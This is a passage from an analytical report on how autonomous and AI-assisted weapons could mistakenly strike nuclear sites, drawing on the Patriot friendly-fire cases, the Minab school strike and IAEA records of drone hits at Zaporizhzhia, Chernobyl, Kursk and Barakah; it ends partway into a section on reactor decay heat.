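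Other safeguards also failed to catch the errors. Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio query, but the board found that it "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters. The board said a Patriot crew on the battlefield could be "very much alone", with nobody to tell them that the object on their screen was a returning Tornado.

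The board called Patriot's operating procedure "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained crews to trust the software. *"HUNDREDS" OF PATRIOT FALSE ALARMS*, published in 2004, quotes a log from about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override". The weapon selected and attacked a target that did not exist, without a human decision. A Patriot operating this way meets the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, even with a crew sitting in front of it.

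Investigators have disagreed about where the fault lay. A British minister blamed both the failure of the Tornado's identification device and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on their equipment. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot operators had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

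Hawley traces the problem to before the war, when a series of tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects it detected. Developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Instead, the organisation taught crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement, arguing that a gap between Army users and software contractors during development was central to the accidents. Hawley's account is the most persuasive of these because it explains why the software and the people failed together, and because he had read the boards of inquiry's documents.

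His findings about the Patriot can be applied to ground targets with some caution, because a Patriot classifies objects by how they fly, whereas a drone with a camera classifies them by shape. But an army could easily make the same mistake of not telling the person who switches the weapon on about a known weakness.

### Unfamiliar scenes and broad target profiles

Patriot's designers had built it to handle heavy missile attacks, and the board thought its software and displays were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. Similarly, software that learns from examples works best on scenes that resemble its training data. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) warns that such software may malfunction when real conditions differ from that data.

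Maven, which only assists people and does not fire weapons, is a documented example of AI struggling to recognise targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys have hindered it, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. Marines exposed the same weakness in a Pentagon test when they somersaulted past a recognition system undetected.

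Reactor buildings and dam control rooms are presumably rare in combat footage, so software trained on such footage has had few examples of them to learn from. A simple classifier scores each object against a fixed list of classes. Unless its designers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects, it may give an unfamiliar building a high score for the wrong class. An opponent can also deceive a weapon's sensors so that it attacks something harmless or fails to attack a real target.

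A weapon can also recognise an object correctly and still hit the wrong site. If its target profile is "truck" or "fuel tank", a truck or fuel tank at a nuclear plant matches the profile as well as one at an army depot, so better recognition would not help.

The nearest documented case is the Zaporizhzhia strike, which involved autonomy, since the drone's software was probably looking for propane tanks. A propane tank's shape does not show whether it supplies an army. Military vehicles parked at a power station pose a harder version of this problem, because a vehicle may be a lawful target even though attacking it there is dangerous.

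Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, why earlier autonomous weapons caused less worry about hitting the wrong site. A ship's automatic gun sits next to its crew and fires at objects in the air, so the crew have a fair idea of what might trigger it. A drone that crosses 50 kilometres looking for fuel tanks will come across tanks its user doesn't know about. Kayser and Pletsch want users to be able to limit the area, duration and types of target before launch.

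### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

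People choose a Tomahawk's target in advance, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. How the school in Minab got onto a target list is still relevant, because an autonomous weapon could have used the same list.

The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017. By 2018, commercial images showed a football field and brightly painted structures.

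The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. It says at least one American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database that the military uses for targeting. The main database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that the building came up for review again in later years, but the entry did not change.

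The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials used satellite images around seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. The military may have used older or poorer images than the report suggests, or someone may have seen the playground and not recognized it as a sign of a school.

If a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst is right, this was not an isolated bad entry. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes the account he gave in a documentary. He said the rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but many records had gone years without review, and superiors accepted this. He is only one witness, but his account is consistent with other reporting. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School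 in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (Oman Observer) reports that Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the agency, and that intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery before a strike.

Staff had little time for each target, given the 1,000 or more on the first day. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff finish in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, leaving Central Command, which ran the campaign, with one of its ten specialists. No specialist looked at the Minab site, and the rules did not require one to.

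AI's role in the strike is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Klare (2026) repeats that remark in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* and calls AI's role unclear. Bloomberg's sources later said the site had passed through Maven with its old label and come out among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some officers had expected Maven to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence.

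These accounts are consistent if the data was wrong and the software passed the error on. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, classified the building as military by itself, or decided on the attack. Its maker, Palantir, says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that searches for reasons to disqualify a target, which has reportedly already found some anomalies. So software could have helped to catch the error, although nobody had set Maven up to do that.

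Blind faith in computers may not fully explain the Minab school strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency". If so, people at Central Command saved time both by trusting software too much and by ignoring its warnings.

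Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, but the Associated Press (2026) noted that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing and now intends to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

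Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

Even the full report may not show what AI did. After an American strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student in 2024, a military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had supported the strike. Nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes if the military doesn't record which strikes AI assisted.

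A large nuclear plant is unlikely to be listed in a database as a barracks, because its position and purpose are public. Errors are more likely for the ordinary buildings around it and for sites whose use has changed. Someone might list a permanently closed reactor as disused, for example, even though used fuel is still stored there. This is an inference from Minab, and no such entry has come to light. In a case like Minab, an autonomous weapon with a camera might do better than a Tomahawk if someone had thought beforehand to make its software recognise a playground and break off.

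### Drones that lose their way

Even with accurate maps, a drone can strike the wrong site if it has the wrong position for itself. Many long-range drones navigate by satellite, and when jamming blocks the signal they estimate their position from their speed and heading. The error grows with distance. A two-degree heading error puts a drone about 3.5 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres. Spoofing, which sends the drone a false signal, can be worse because the drone may follow that signal without detecting a problem.

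Jamming appears to have sent several drones across borders. In August 2025 one crashed in a field in southern Estonia, and the Estonian security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted on its way to a target in Russia. The following month about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in a single night. Belarus blamed jamming, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. In March 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russia's Baltic ports, a drone arriving from Russian airspace hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia.

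The Auvere power plant burns oil shale, and nobody has shown that any of these drones selected its own target. Onboard vision makes a drone less likely to drift into another country. But if it does drift and its software starts looking for targets, it will search an area no commander has examined. That may be more dangerous than an ordinary stray drone, which hits whatever lies beneath it, usually a field.

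Air defence can also send a weapon or its debris to the wrong site. A missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022 was probably a Ukrainian interceptor that had missed its target, according to Poland and NATO. Successful interceptions can cause damage too. Russia said its Kursk nuclear plant was damaged in August 2025 when a drone exploded as defenders brought it down. Both kinds of accident can happen whether a person or an AI chose the weapon's target.

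A weapon that chooses its own target can also hit something else on the way, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did. Choosing the right target would not have protected the people sheltering beside the apartment building.

### How small chances add up

Suppose each drone flight has a small chance p of mistakenly striking a nuclear plant or a dam. If the flights are independent, the chance that N flights all avoid such a strike is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

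If each flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking the wrong site (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such strike would be about 10 per cent over 10,000 flights, 63 per cent over 100,000 and 95 per cent over 300,000. Ukraine builds so many drones that flight totals like these would be realistic even if only a small share were autonomous.

Nobody has measured p, and it must vary enormously from one flight to the next. Most small drones attack trenches and vehicles near the front and could not reach a nuclear plant. A fleet of long-range drones searching for industrial targets in a region with a reactor is much more dangerous than average.

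The formula also assumes that flights are independent, which is wrong for drones that share software and map data and face the same jamming. In another invented example, an army flies 1,000 drones a day for 100 days. Each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault, such as a bad software update, affects the whole fleet. If that happens, each drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a protected site that day. On all other days the risk is zero. The average risk per flight is still 1 in 100,000.

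| Over 100,000 flights | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per flight | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one mistaken strike | 63% | About 10% |
| Average number of mistaken strikes, if there are any | 1.6 | 10.5 |

When the drones share the same errors, the army will probably get through all 100 days without an accident, and its commanders may conclude that the drones are safe. A test that reports only the average error rate does not show whether a fleet's errors are shared or independent.

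In both of the cases above, investigators found causes shared across units or targets. Patriot units used the same classification software, and their crews had learned the same habits. At Central Command, one database supplied targets for the whole opening assault. If the former analyst's description of the database is accurate, Minab may not have been the only target with an outdated entry.

### What a person can catch

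One remedy is to have a person check each target before the weapon fires, but how well this works depends on what that person can see. In the example with 5 launchers and 1,000 other objects, suppose a reviewer has a recent, sharp picture of every object the software marks, rejects nine out of ten false alarms and approves all the real launchers. The expected number of wrong attacks falls from 1 to 0.1, and their share of all attacks falls from 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the reviewer sees only the word "launcher" on a screen, the share stays at 18 per cent.

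Minab was closer to the second situation. The people who handled the target were highly confident that it was an IRGC facility because the database listed it as one. A recent photograph, the analyst's note from 2019 or a civilian-harm specialist could have added information that another officer reading the same entry could not, because each was a separate source.

Even with good information, people may defer to the machine, as Crootof warned. This is automation bias, which Hawley defines as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". He describes how it makes operators stop monitoring closely. He attributes this to training rather than laziness, because Patriot crews had practised fixed routines until they were good at them, and the routines left little room for doubt. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence accidents, examines the Patriot shootings alongside three airliners shot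 down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, so the problem is not confined to one army or one machine.

The human analysts in the Pentagon's comparison were far more accurate than Maven, but they still identified only 84 per cent of objects correctly.

After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. Hawley agreed, but cautioned that a soldier who approves every recommendation isn't really in control. Both also wanted training to change, and the board asked for exercises with confusing situations and surprises. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly say that targeting staff increasingly ratify what the software produces. They defend the slow steps that armies are keen to remove, because those steps give people time to ask where information came from.

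With an autonomous weapon, most of this checking has to happen before launch. An officer can check that the map is recent, the target profile isn't too broad and the search area contains no power station. These checks could catch an error like the one at Minab, but not a misread shape, a spoofed position or a collision on the way, because those happen after launch. If the drone carries an antenna, someone may still be able to call it off.

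## What strikes on nuclear sites since 2022 show

Drones, shells and falling wreckage have hit nuclear sites in Ukraine, Russia and the United Arab Emirates since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They have mostly struck power lines, outlying buildings and people. No public evidence shows that software chose the target in any of these strikes, but for most of them there is no public information about how the weapon was guided.

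The best evidence on damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which has kept inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022 and also has teams at Ukraine's other plants. Inspectors can examine damage, measure radiation and question staff, but the agency does not name attackers. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in 2024 that it would first need "indisputable evidence" of where a weapon came from, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'*. The agency also separates what its own staff saw from what a government told it, a distinction that news headlines often omit.

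### Power lines at Zaporizhzhia

All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia are in cold shutdown but still need electricity for cooling. Before the war the plant had ten power lines. By late May 2025 it had one, according to the IAEA's *Update 293*.

A second line later came back, but on 13 December 2025 military activity elsewhere on the grid cut both lines for more than two hours. The IAEA's *Update 333* counted this as the plant's twelfth complete loss of off-site power since the invasion. The fifteenth came on 26 April 2026 and lasted about an hour, according to the IAEA's *Update 348*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) put the count at 28 by 25 November 2026. The average therefore rose from about one loss every four months up to December 2025 to about one every three weeks after that.

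That increase could have happened without heavier fighting near the lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line is out of service 5 per cent of the time and that lines fail independently. A plant with one line would then be without grid power 5 per cent of the time, 20 times as long as a plant with two lines (0.25 per cent). The real lines do not fail independently, as the December outage showed, so a second line helps less than this, but it still helps a lot. That is why Grossi wants both sides to allow repairs to the plant's other main line, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska. Alexey Likhachev, head of Russia's state nuclear corporation Rosatom, said in August that Russian crews had repaired a second line in June but that it was still not connected, according to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine attempted to strike Zaporizhzhia spent fuel storage, says Russia's Rosatom*.

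The last power line failed at 05:28 on 25 November. Four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically, and staff later switched off two of them to save fuel. They also turned off the site's heating and all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, leaving only the cooling pumps for the spent fuel pools at Units 1 and 6 running. Coolant temperatures stayed within normal limits but were rising, so staff would have to restart pumps from time to time. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days and began negotiating a local ceasefire, the plant's ninth of the war, so that engineers could reach the line.

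The staff could do without those pumps only because decay heat had fallen so far during the long shutdown. But every loss of outside power uses up diesel and makes the plant rely again on the same generators, whose failure would cause a station blackout.

The IAEA attributed the outage to military activity without saying whose. Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, blamed Russian shelling on the far bank of the Dnipro, 13 kilometres from a substation on the line, according to UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). If Energoatom is right, autonomy played no part, and the attackers may not have been thinking of the plant.

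In early 2026, attacks on Ukraine's grid disconnected its lines to neighbouring countries and set off cascading failures. One reactor shut down automatically, others had to reduce power, and the Chernobyl site lost all its off-site power, according to the IAEA's *Update 339*. No-fire zones around every nuclear plant in the country would not have prevented this.

An autonomous weapon could do similar damage even if it identified its target correctly. A drone looking for transformers could destroy one and cut off power to a reactor many kilometres away. In the nearest real example, drones repeatedly attacked transformers at the thermal power station next to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in early October 2026, threatening the plant's electricity supply. Kyiv Independent's *Drone strike kills worker at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant, IAEA says* describes those attacks but gives no details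 of how the drones found the transformers.

### The turbine building and the burned fibre

On 30 May 2026 a drone hit the turbine building next to Zaporizhzhia's Unit 6 reactor. IAEA inspectors visited the following morning and saw damage to a metal access hatch several levels up, a few pieces of debris and the burned remains of optical fibre on the ground, all of which they considered consistent with a drone. They had to take shelter during the inspection because soldiers were shooting at other drones nearby. Radiation levels were normal.

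Inspectors who examined the damage further found a hole in the wall and damage to the metal cladding of an empty pipe a few metres from the point of impact, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* (2026). Rosatom said the strike had not damaged any core equipment. Grossi said it was the first time since April 2024 that military activity had directly affected the site. Reports of drones in 2025 don't contradict this, because their reported target, the plant's training centre, is just outside the perimeter, according to the IAEA's *Update 295* (2025).

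The fibre found at the turbine building is the best physical clue to a weapon's guidance in any of these cases. Pilots control fibre-optic drones through the cable, so a person was probably steering, and this strike has the strongest evidence against autonomy. But the IAEA has not published an analysis connecting the fibre to the drone that made the hole, and the fibre could have come from another flight, since these drones trail their cable behind them. The drone may also have had terminal guidance, which would have steered it automatically during its final approach.

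*Drone Hits Captured Nuclear Plant in Ukraine* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that Rosatom accused Ukraine and claimed that fibre-optic control ruled out "the possibility of an accidental strike". Fibre-optic control is much stronger evidence that a person was flying the drone than that the strike was deliberate, because a pilot can misjudge a building or lose control. Ukraine's foreign ministry replied that the country had no reason to attack its own plant, which it wants back. Ukraine's southern command said it had no fibre-optic drone able to carry the payload in question to the plant, according to Babel.

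Neither reply establishes who carried out the attack. Both armies fly fibre-optic drones, so the cable could have come from either side, and outsiders can't easily check the range of a drone that Ukraine says it does not have.

### Workers, a fire station and a fuel store

After May the strikes around Zaporizhzhia became more frequent and deadlier. On 30 June drones badly damaged a fire station in Enerhodar, the town where most of the plant's staff live. The station backs up the plant's own fire brigade in a large emergency. Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026) reported that damage to the building and several fire engines had largely put the station out of action. This left the plant less able to deal with a reactor system failure, though none had occurred.

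Early on 1 August, according to Likhachev, a drone hit the covered walkway between the six reactor units. He said it struck a few metres from the reactor compartment of Unit 3 and did not explode.

On 18 August a drone exploded at a bus stop used by people travelling to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, killing one person and injuring 15, three of them seriously. The plant's director called it the worst event the plant had faced, according to Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026).

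A week later the IAEA reported three drone incidents in two days. The first, near the cooling pond, injured two workers. In the others, one drone hit the spent fuel storage area and another hit a reactor unit's spray device (Okuroğlu, 2026, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi'den Zaporijya Nükleer Santrali'ne İHA saldırısı sonrası itidal çağrısı*). Radiation stayed normal. The plant's Russian management blamed Ukraine and said the fuel store had suffered no significant damage, in a statement carried by TASS (*Ukrainian forces strike dry spent nuclear fuel storage facility at Zaporozhye NPP*). Likhachev had already accused Ukraine of trying to hit the same store in late July. Two attempts on the same building would suggest deliberate targeting, but only Rosatom has reported the earlier one.

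More staff died in the autumn. A drone killed a worker from the plant's repair workshop, reportedly a welder, on 29 October, and another killed an electrician on his way to work on 9 November. Katola (2026) reports in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* that Rosatom blamed Ukraine for the electrician's death. She counts three deaths of plant staff in the IAEA's reports from 29 October onwards, one of them based only on statements by Russian officials. In a separate case, World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* relays a Russian report that a drone killed the plant's chief engineer near the site. The IAEA condemned the killing but attributed the information to Russia.

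A drone disabled weather instruments at the Zaporizhzhia plant's radiation monitoring laboratory, and IAEA inspectors saw the damage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Says Drone Damaged Equipment at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant in Ukraine*. Even small equipment losses like this can matter in an accident, because emergency planners would want to know which way the wind was blowing after a radioactive release.

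Nobody has published how any of the drones in this series were guided. An attack on a bus stop looks like the work of a pilot hunting people, as both armies' pilots do near the front. Software whose target profile includes vehicles or people could also have selected the target, but a pilot is more likely because piloted drones are far more common.

### The shelter and the fuel store at Chernobyl

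The strike with the most lasting effect on a safety structure was at Chernobyl, which no longer produces electricity. Unit 4 exploded in 1986, and since 2016 its remains have been covered by the New Safe Confinement, a huge steel arch that keeps radioactive material in and the weather out. At 01:50 on 14 February 2025, the IAEA's team at the site heard an explosion and then saw smoke and fire. Ukraine told the team that a drone had struck the arch, and the team could see a breach in its outer layer, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025). Radiation levels remained normal and stable.

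One drone and the fire it started did more damage than was apparent that morning. A later IAEA mission found that the arch, built to confine radioactive material, had "lost its primary safety functions, including the confinement capability", as quoted in Dawn's *IAEA says Russian strike damaged Chernobyl's radiation shield*. No release followed, and the arch's load-bearing structure and monitoring systems had no permanent damage. Workers had made limited temporary repairs to the roof, but Grossi said full restoration was still essential to prevent further deterioration.

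Ukraine blamed Russia for the drone strike, and Moscow denied responsibility, according to NDTV Profit's *Russia Drone Strike Hits Chernobyl Nuclear Fuel Facility* (2026). Dawn's headline says the IAEA called it a Russian strike, but the agency's statement on the day of the strike did not identify the attacker, the type of drone or how it was guided.

On 7 June 2026 a drone hit the central store for spent fuel from Ukraine's working reactors, which is in the Chernobyl exclusion zone. IAEA head Rafael Grossi described significant structural damage to the building where the store receives fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026). The building also housed an office for IAEA inspectors.

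Reports differ on how near the drone came to nuclear fuel. Grossi first said that large amounts of nuclear material were just metres from the damaged building, according to The Insider's *Russia launches drone strike on spent nuclear fuel facility at Chornobyl*. After inspecting the site, his experts reported that the full casks had been a few hundred metres away and that the closer ones were empty, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *No timeline for Chornobyl nuclear waste site restart after Russian strikes*. The second account deserves more trust because it came after the inspection, though the experts relied on what staff told them. Grossi still called the strike a close call. The store could no longer receive fuel, and nobody could say when it would reopen.

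Ukraine's security service found wreckage and identified the drone as a Geran-2, the Russian version of the long-range Shahed. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia had chosen the store deliberately. The Russian defence ministry's report for that day listed fuel depots, drone launch sites and other targets but did not mention the store.

Autonomy is harder to rule out for this strike than for the others. A basic Geran flies to coordinates that someone enters before launch, but some newer ones carry image-processing computers. The Insider's report of the security service's account gives the type of drone but not what was on board. The drone was still most likely following preset coordinates, as this type normally does. If so, it might have hit the store because a person chose it, because the coordinates were wrong or because jamming pushed the drone off course.

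The number of drones flying near Ukraine's nuclear sites makes stray hits more plausible. Over two weeks in May and June 2026, IAEA teams counted more than 100 in the observation zones around the sites. In late November the agency reported 91 drone alerts at Chernobyl alone, and some drones came within 100 metres of the fuel store that had been hit in June. Most were presumably heading elsewhere. A drone searching for its own target might attack a site that a drone with preset coordinates would fly past.

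### Kursk and Novovoronezh

In September 2026 a drone hit a cooling tower at Russia's Kursk nuclear plant. The tower removes waste heat from electricity production and does not hold in radioactive material. The reactor kept running as before and there was no fire, according to Asianet Newsable's *IAEA Condemns Drone Attack on Kursk Nuclear Plant*. The IAEA was relaying what it had been told, not its own findings, and did not say who sent the drone or how it was guided.

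Kursk had reportedly been hit before the strike on the tower. Russia's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that a drone had damaged the wall of a nuclear waste store there, and Russia also reported damage from the drone that defenders brought down in August 2025. In November 2025 Rosatom reported a Ukrainian drone attack on another Russian plant, Novovoronezh, and said that falling wreckage had damaged electrical equipment. This is one side's account, but the problem it describes is common. Shooting down a drone near a plant can prevent a direct hit, but defenders can't choose where the wreckage lands.

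Shooting drones down further from a plant is safer but does not remove the risk. When Ukraine shot down two drones 5 and 20 kilometres from its Khmelnytskyi plant, blast waves broke 26 windows there and briefly cut power to two radiation monitoring stations. The IAEA's *Update 191* found no effect on the plant's safety.

Whether a drone is autonomous doesn't affect where its wreckage lands. Autonomy could have sent a drone towards either Russian plant, but nothing published about them shows that it did.

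### Barakah and Bushehr

Barakah, on the coast of Abu Dhabi, is the only plant outside Russia and Ukraine where a strike since 2022 is known to have cut a reactor's off-site power. On 17 May 2026 three drones entered the United Arab Emirates from the direction of the western border. Air defences stopped two. The third started a fire in an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and Unit 3 had to switch to its emergency diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal.

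Engineers soon restored off-site power. In October, six IAEA experts spent eight days reviewing the response at the government's request. They praised it and recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient and coordinating safety and security more closely. The backups worked, and they were needed because the strike hit equipment outside the inner perimeter.

The experts were there to study the emergency response, not the drone. The IAEA (2026) had told its board in June that the drone carried a significant explosive payload, which makes a stray reconnaissance flight unlikely. According to a photo caption in The National's *Nuclear watchdog praises UAE response to drone strike on Barakah plant* (2026), the drone came from Iraq. An operator there would have been far beyond the usual range of a direct radio link, but the distance is not evidence of autonomy, since a drone can fly that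 far using coordinates entered before launch. It is not publicly known whether anyone meant to hit the generator, or the plant at all.

Reports about Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant on the Gulf, seem to contradict each other. A report in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, described a hit within the complex. In July, Grossi said that the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026).

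Both can be true, because a nuclear complex covers much more ground than its reactor, and something may have landed inside the boundary without anyone attacking the plant itself. Grossi's agency has not confirmed an attack, but it has not ruled one out either. The safest reading is that a weapon or a piece of one may have come down at Bushehr, and that there is no confirmed attack on its reactor.

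Bushehr is relevant because American forces used AI-assisted targeting in that war. No public record shows that software ever proposed the plant as a target. Targeting staff are unlikely to mislabel a famous reactor, so the lack of a confirmed attack there is little evidence of how they would treat an obscure fuel store.

### Which parts of the sites were hit

| Site and date | What was hit | Effect on safety | Evidence on guidance |
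|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl shelter, February 2025 | Roof and cladding | Lost its confinement function | None public |
| Barakah, May 2026 | Generator outside the inner perimeter | One reactor on emergency diesels | None public |
| Zaporizhzhia turbine building, May 2026 | Wall, hatch and pipe cladding | No damage to core equipment, according to Rosatom | Burned fibre, so probably a pilot |
| Chernobyl fuel store, June 2026 | Fuel reception building | Store unable to receive fuel | Geran-2, guidance not public |
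| Zaporizhzhia fuel store, August 2026 | Storage area | No significant damage, according to the plant | None public |
| Kursk, September 2026 | Cooling tower | Reactor kept running | None public |
| Zaporizhzhia power line, November 2026 | Last line to the grid | Whole plant on emergency diesels | Shelling, according to Energoatom |

No one has reported a release of radioactive material from any of these strikes. Reactors occupy a small part of a large site, so even drones that came down at random would mostly hit something else. The lack of a release therefore doesn't show that attackers always spare the dangerous parts. Two of the hits at Zaporizhzhia were also within metres of a reactor building, if Rosatom's account of the one in August is right.

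The two strikes in the table that put reactors on emergency power both hit electrical equipment (a generator and a power line). Armies attack ordinary industrial objects like these all over Ukraine, so a drone's software could easily include them in its target profile. Reactor buildings are easier to distinguish from ordinary targets because they look unusual and appear on maps.

Responsibility for strikes on nuclear sites in Ukraine is usually disputed. Russia blames Ukraine for strikes on the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia occupies, Ukraine blames Russia for strikes at Chernobyl, and each usually denies or ignores the other's accusation. Headlines then add an attacker to the IAEA's findings, although the agency's practice is not to name one. RT's *МАГАТЭ провело осмотр места атаки ВСУ на ЗАЭС 5 октября* (2026), for example, reports that the agency inspected the site of an attack by Ukrainian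 forces. When even the country behind a strike is in dispute, people rarely ask whether a pilot or an AI classifier picked the building.

### Why no confirmed autonomous strike proves little

The table contains no confirmed case of an autonomous weapon hitting a nuclear site, despite years of attacks. How reassuring this is depends on how likely investigators would have been to recognise one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there had been 20 drone strikes on nuclear sites and that investigators had a 1 in 10 chance of recognising and publicly confirming each autonomous weapon. If three of the 20 drones had chosen their own targets, the chance that nobody would have confirmed any of them is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If none had, the chance is 100 per cent. Somebody who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should respond to the lack of confirmed cases by raising the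 chance that there were no autonomous weapons only slightly, from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.73), or about 58 per cent.

Most or all of these drones were probably not autonomous. Ukraine and Russia mainly use piloted drones and drones with preset coordinates, and the best physical clue, the fibre at the turbine building, suggests that a pilot controlled the drone there.

But the same scarcity means that the absence of a confirmed case doesn't show that autonomous weapons are safe around nuclear plants. If 1 in 100 of the drones flying near these sites were autonomous, and all the drones were equally likely to hit a plant, the chance that all 20 strikes would come from ordinary drones is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. Even if autonomous drones were five times as likely to hit a plant, they would account for only about 5 per cent of strikes, and the chance of none in 20 would still be 36 per cent.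 The strikes so far are mostly evidence of the danger from weapons that armies already use in large numbers.

Better evidence would have to come from wreckage, such as the readable computer that investigators had after the July strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia. After the strike on the turbine building, the IAEA's inspectors had only a few pieces of debris and some burned fibre, and soldiers were shooting at other drones during the inspection. Russia controls the Zaporizhzhia plant and Ukraine controls Chernobyl, so the wreckage usually ends up with the side that has already blamed the other for the strike.

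## What a strike on a reactor or its spent fuel could release

In the strikes since 2022, drones and shells have damaged roofs, walls and power lines, but the nuclear fuel has stayed cool. For a strike to release radioactive material, fuel has to overheat or break apart, and the material then has to get out of the building. Engineers use "source term" to mean the amount, kind and timing of the material released. How much harm a given release does depends on wind, rain and the decisions of local officials.

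Scientists measure radioactivity in becquerels, or radioactive decays per second. Large accidents release petabecquerels (PBq), each a million billion becquerels. Iodine-131 and caesium-137 cause most of the concern. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its activity every eight days. Caesium-137 settles on soil and roofs and takes 30 years to lose half its activity, so it largely determines how long people have to stay away.

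### How fast fuel cools after shutdown

The time available to prevent a meltdown depends on decay heat. A common approximation gives it as a fraction of the reactor's full power:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the heat output before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds.

A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, the size of those at Zaporizhzhia and Bushehr, still produces 32 megawatts of decay heat one hour after shutting down from a year at full power. In the formula, t is 3,600 seconds and T is about 31.5 million seconds. The terms in the bracket are therefore 0.194 and 0.032, and P/P₀ is 0.066 × 0.163, or about 1.1 per cent.

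| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water it could boil away |
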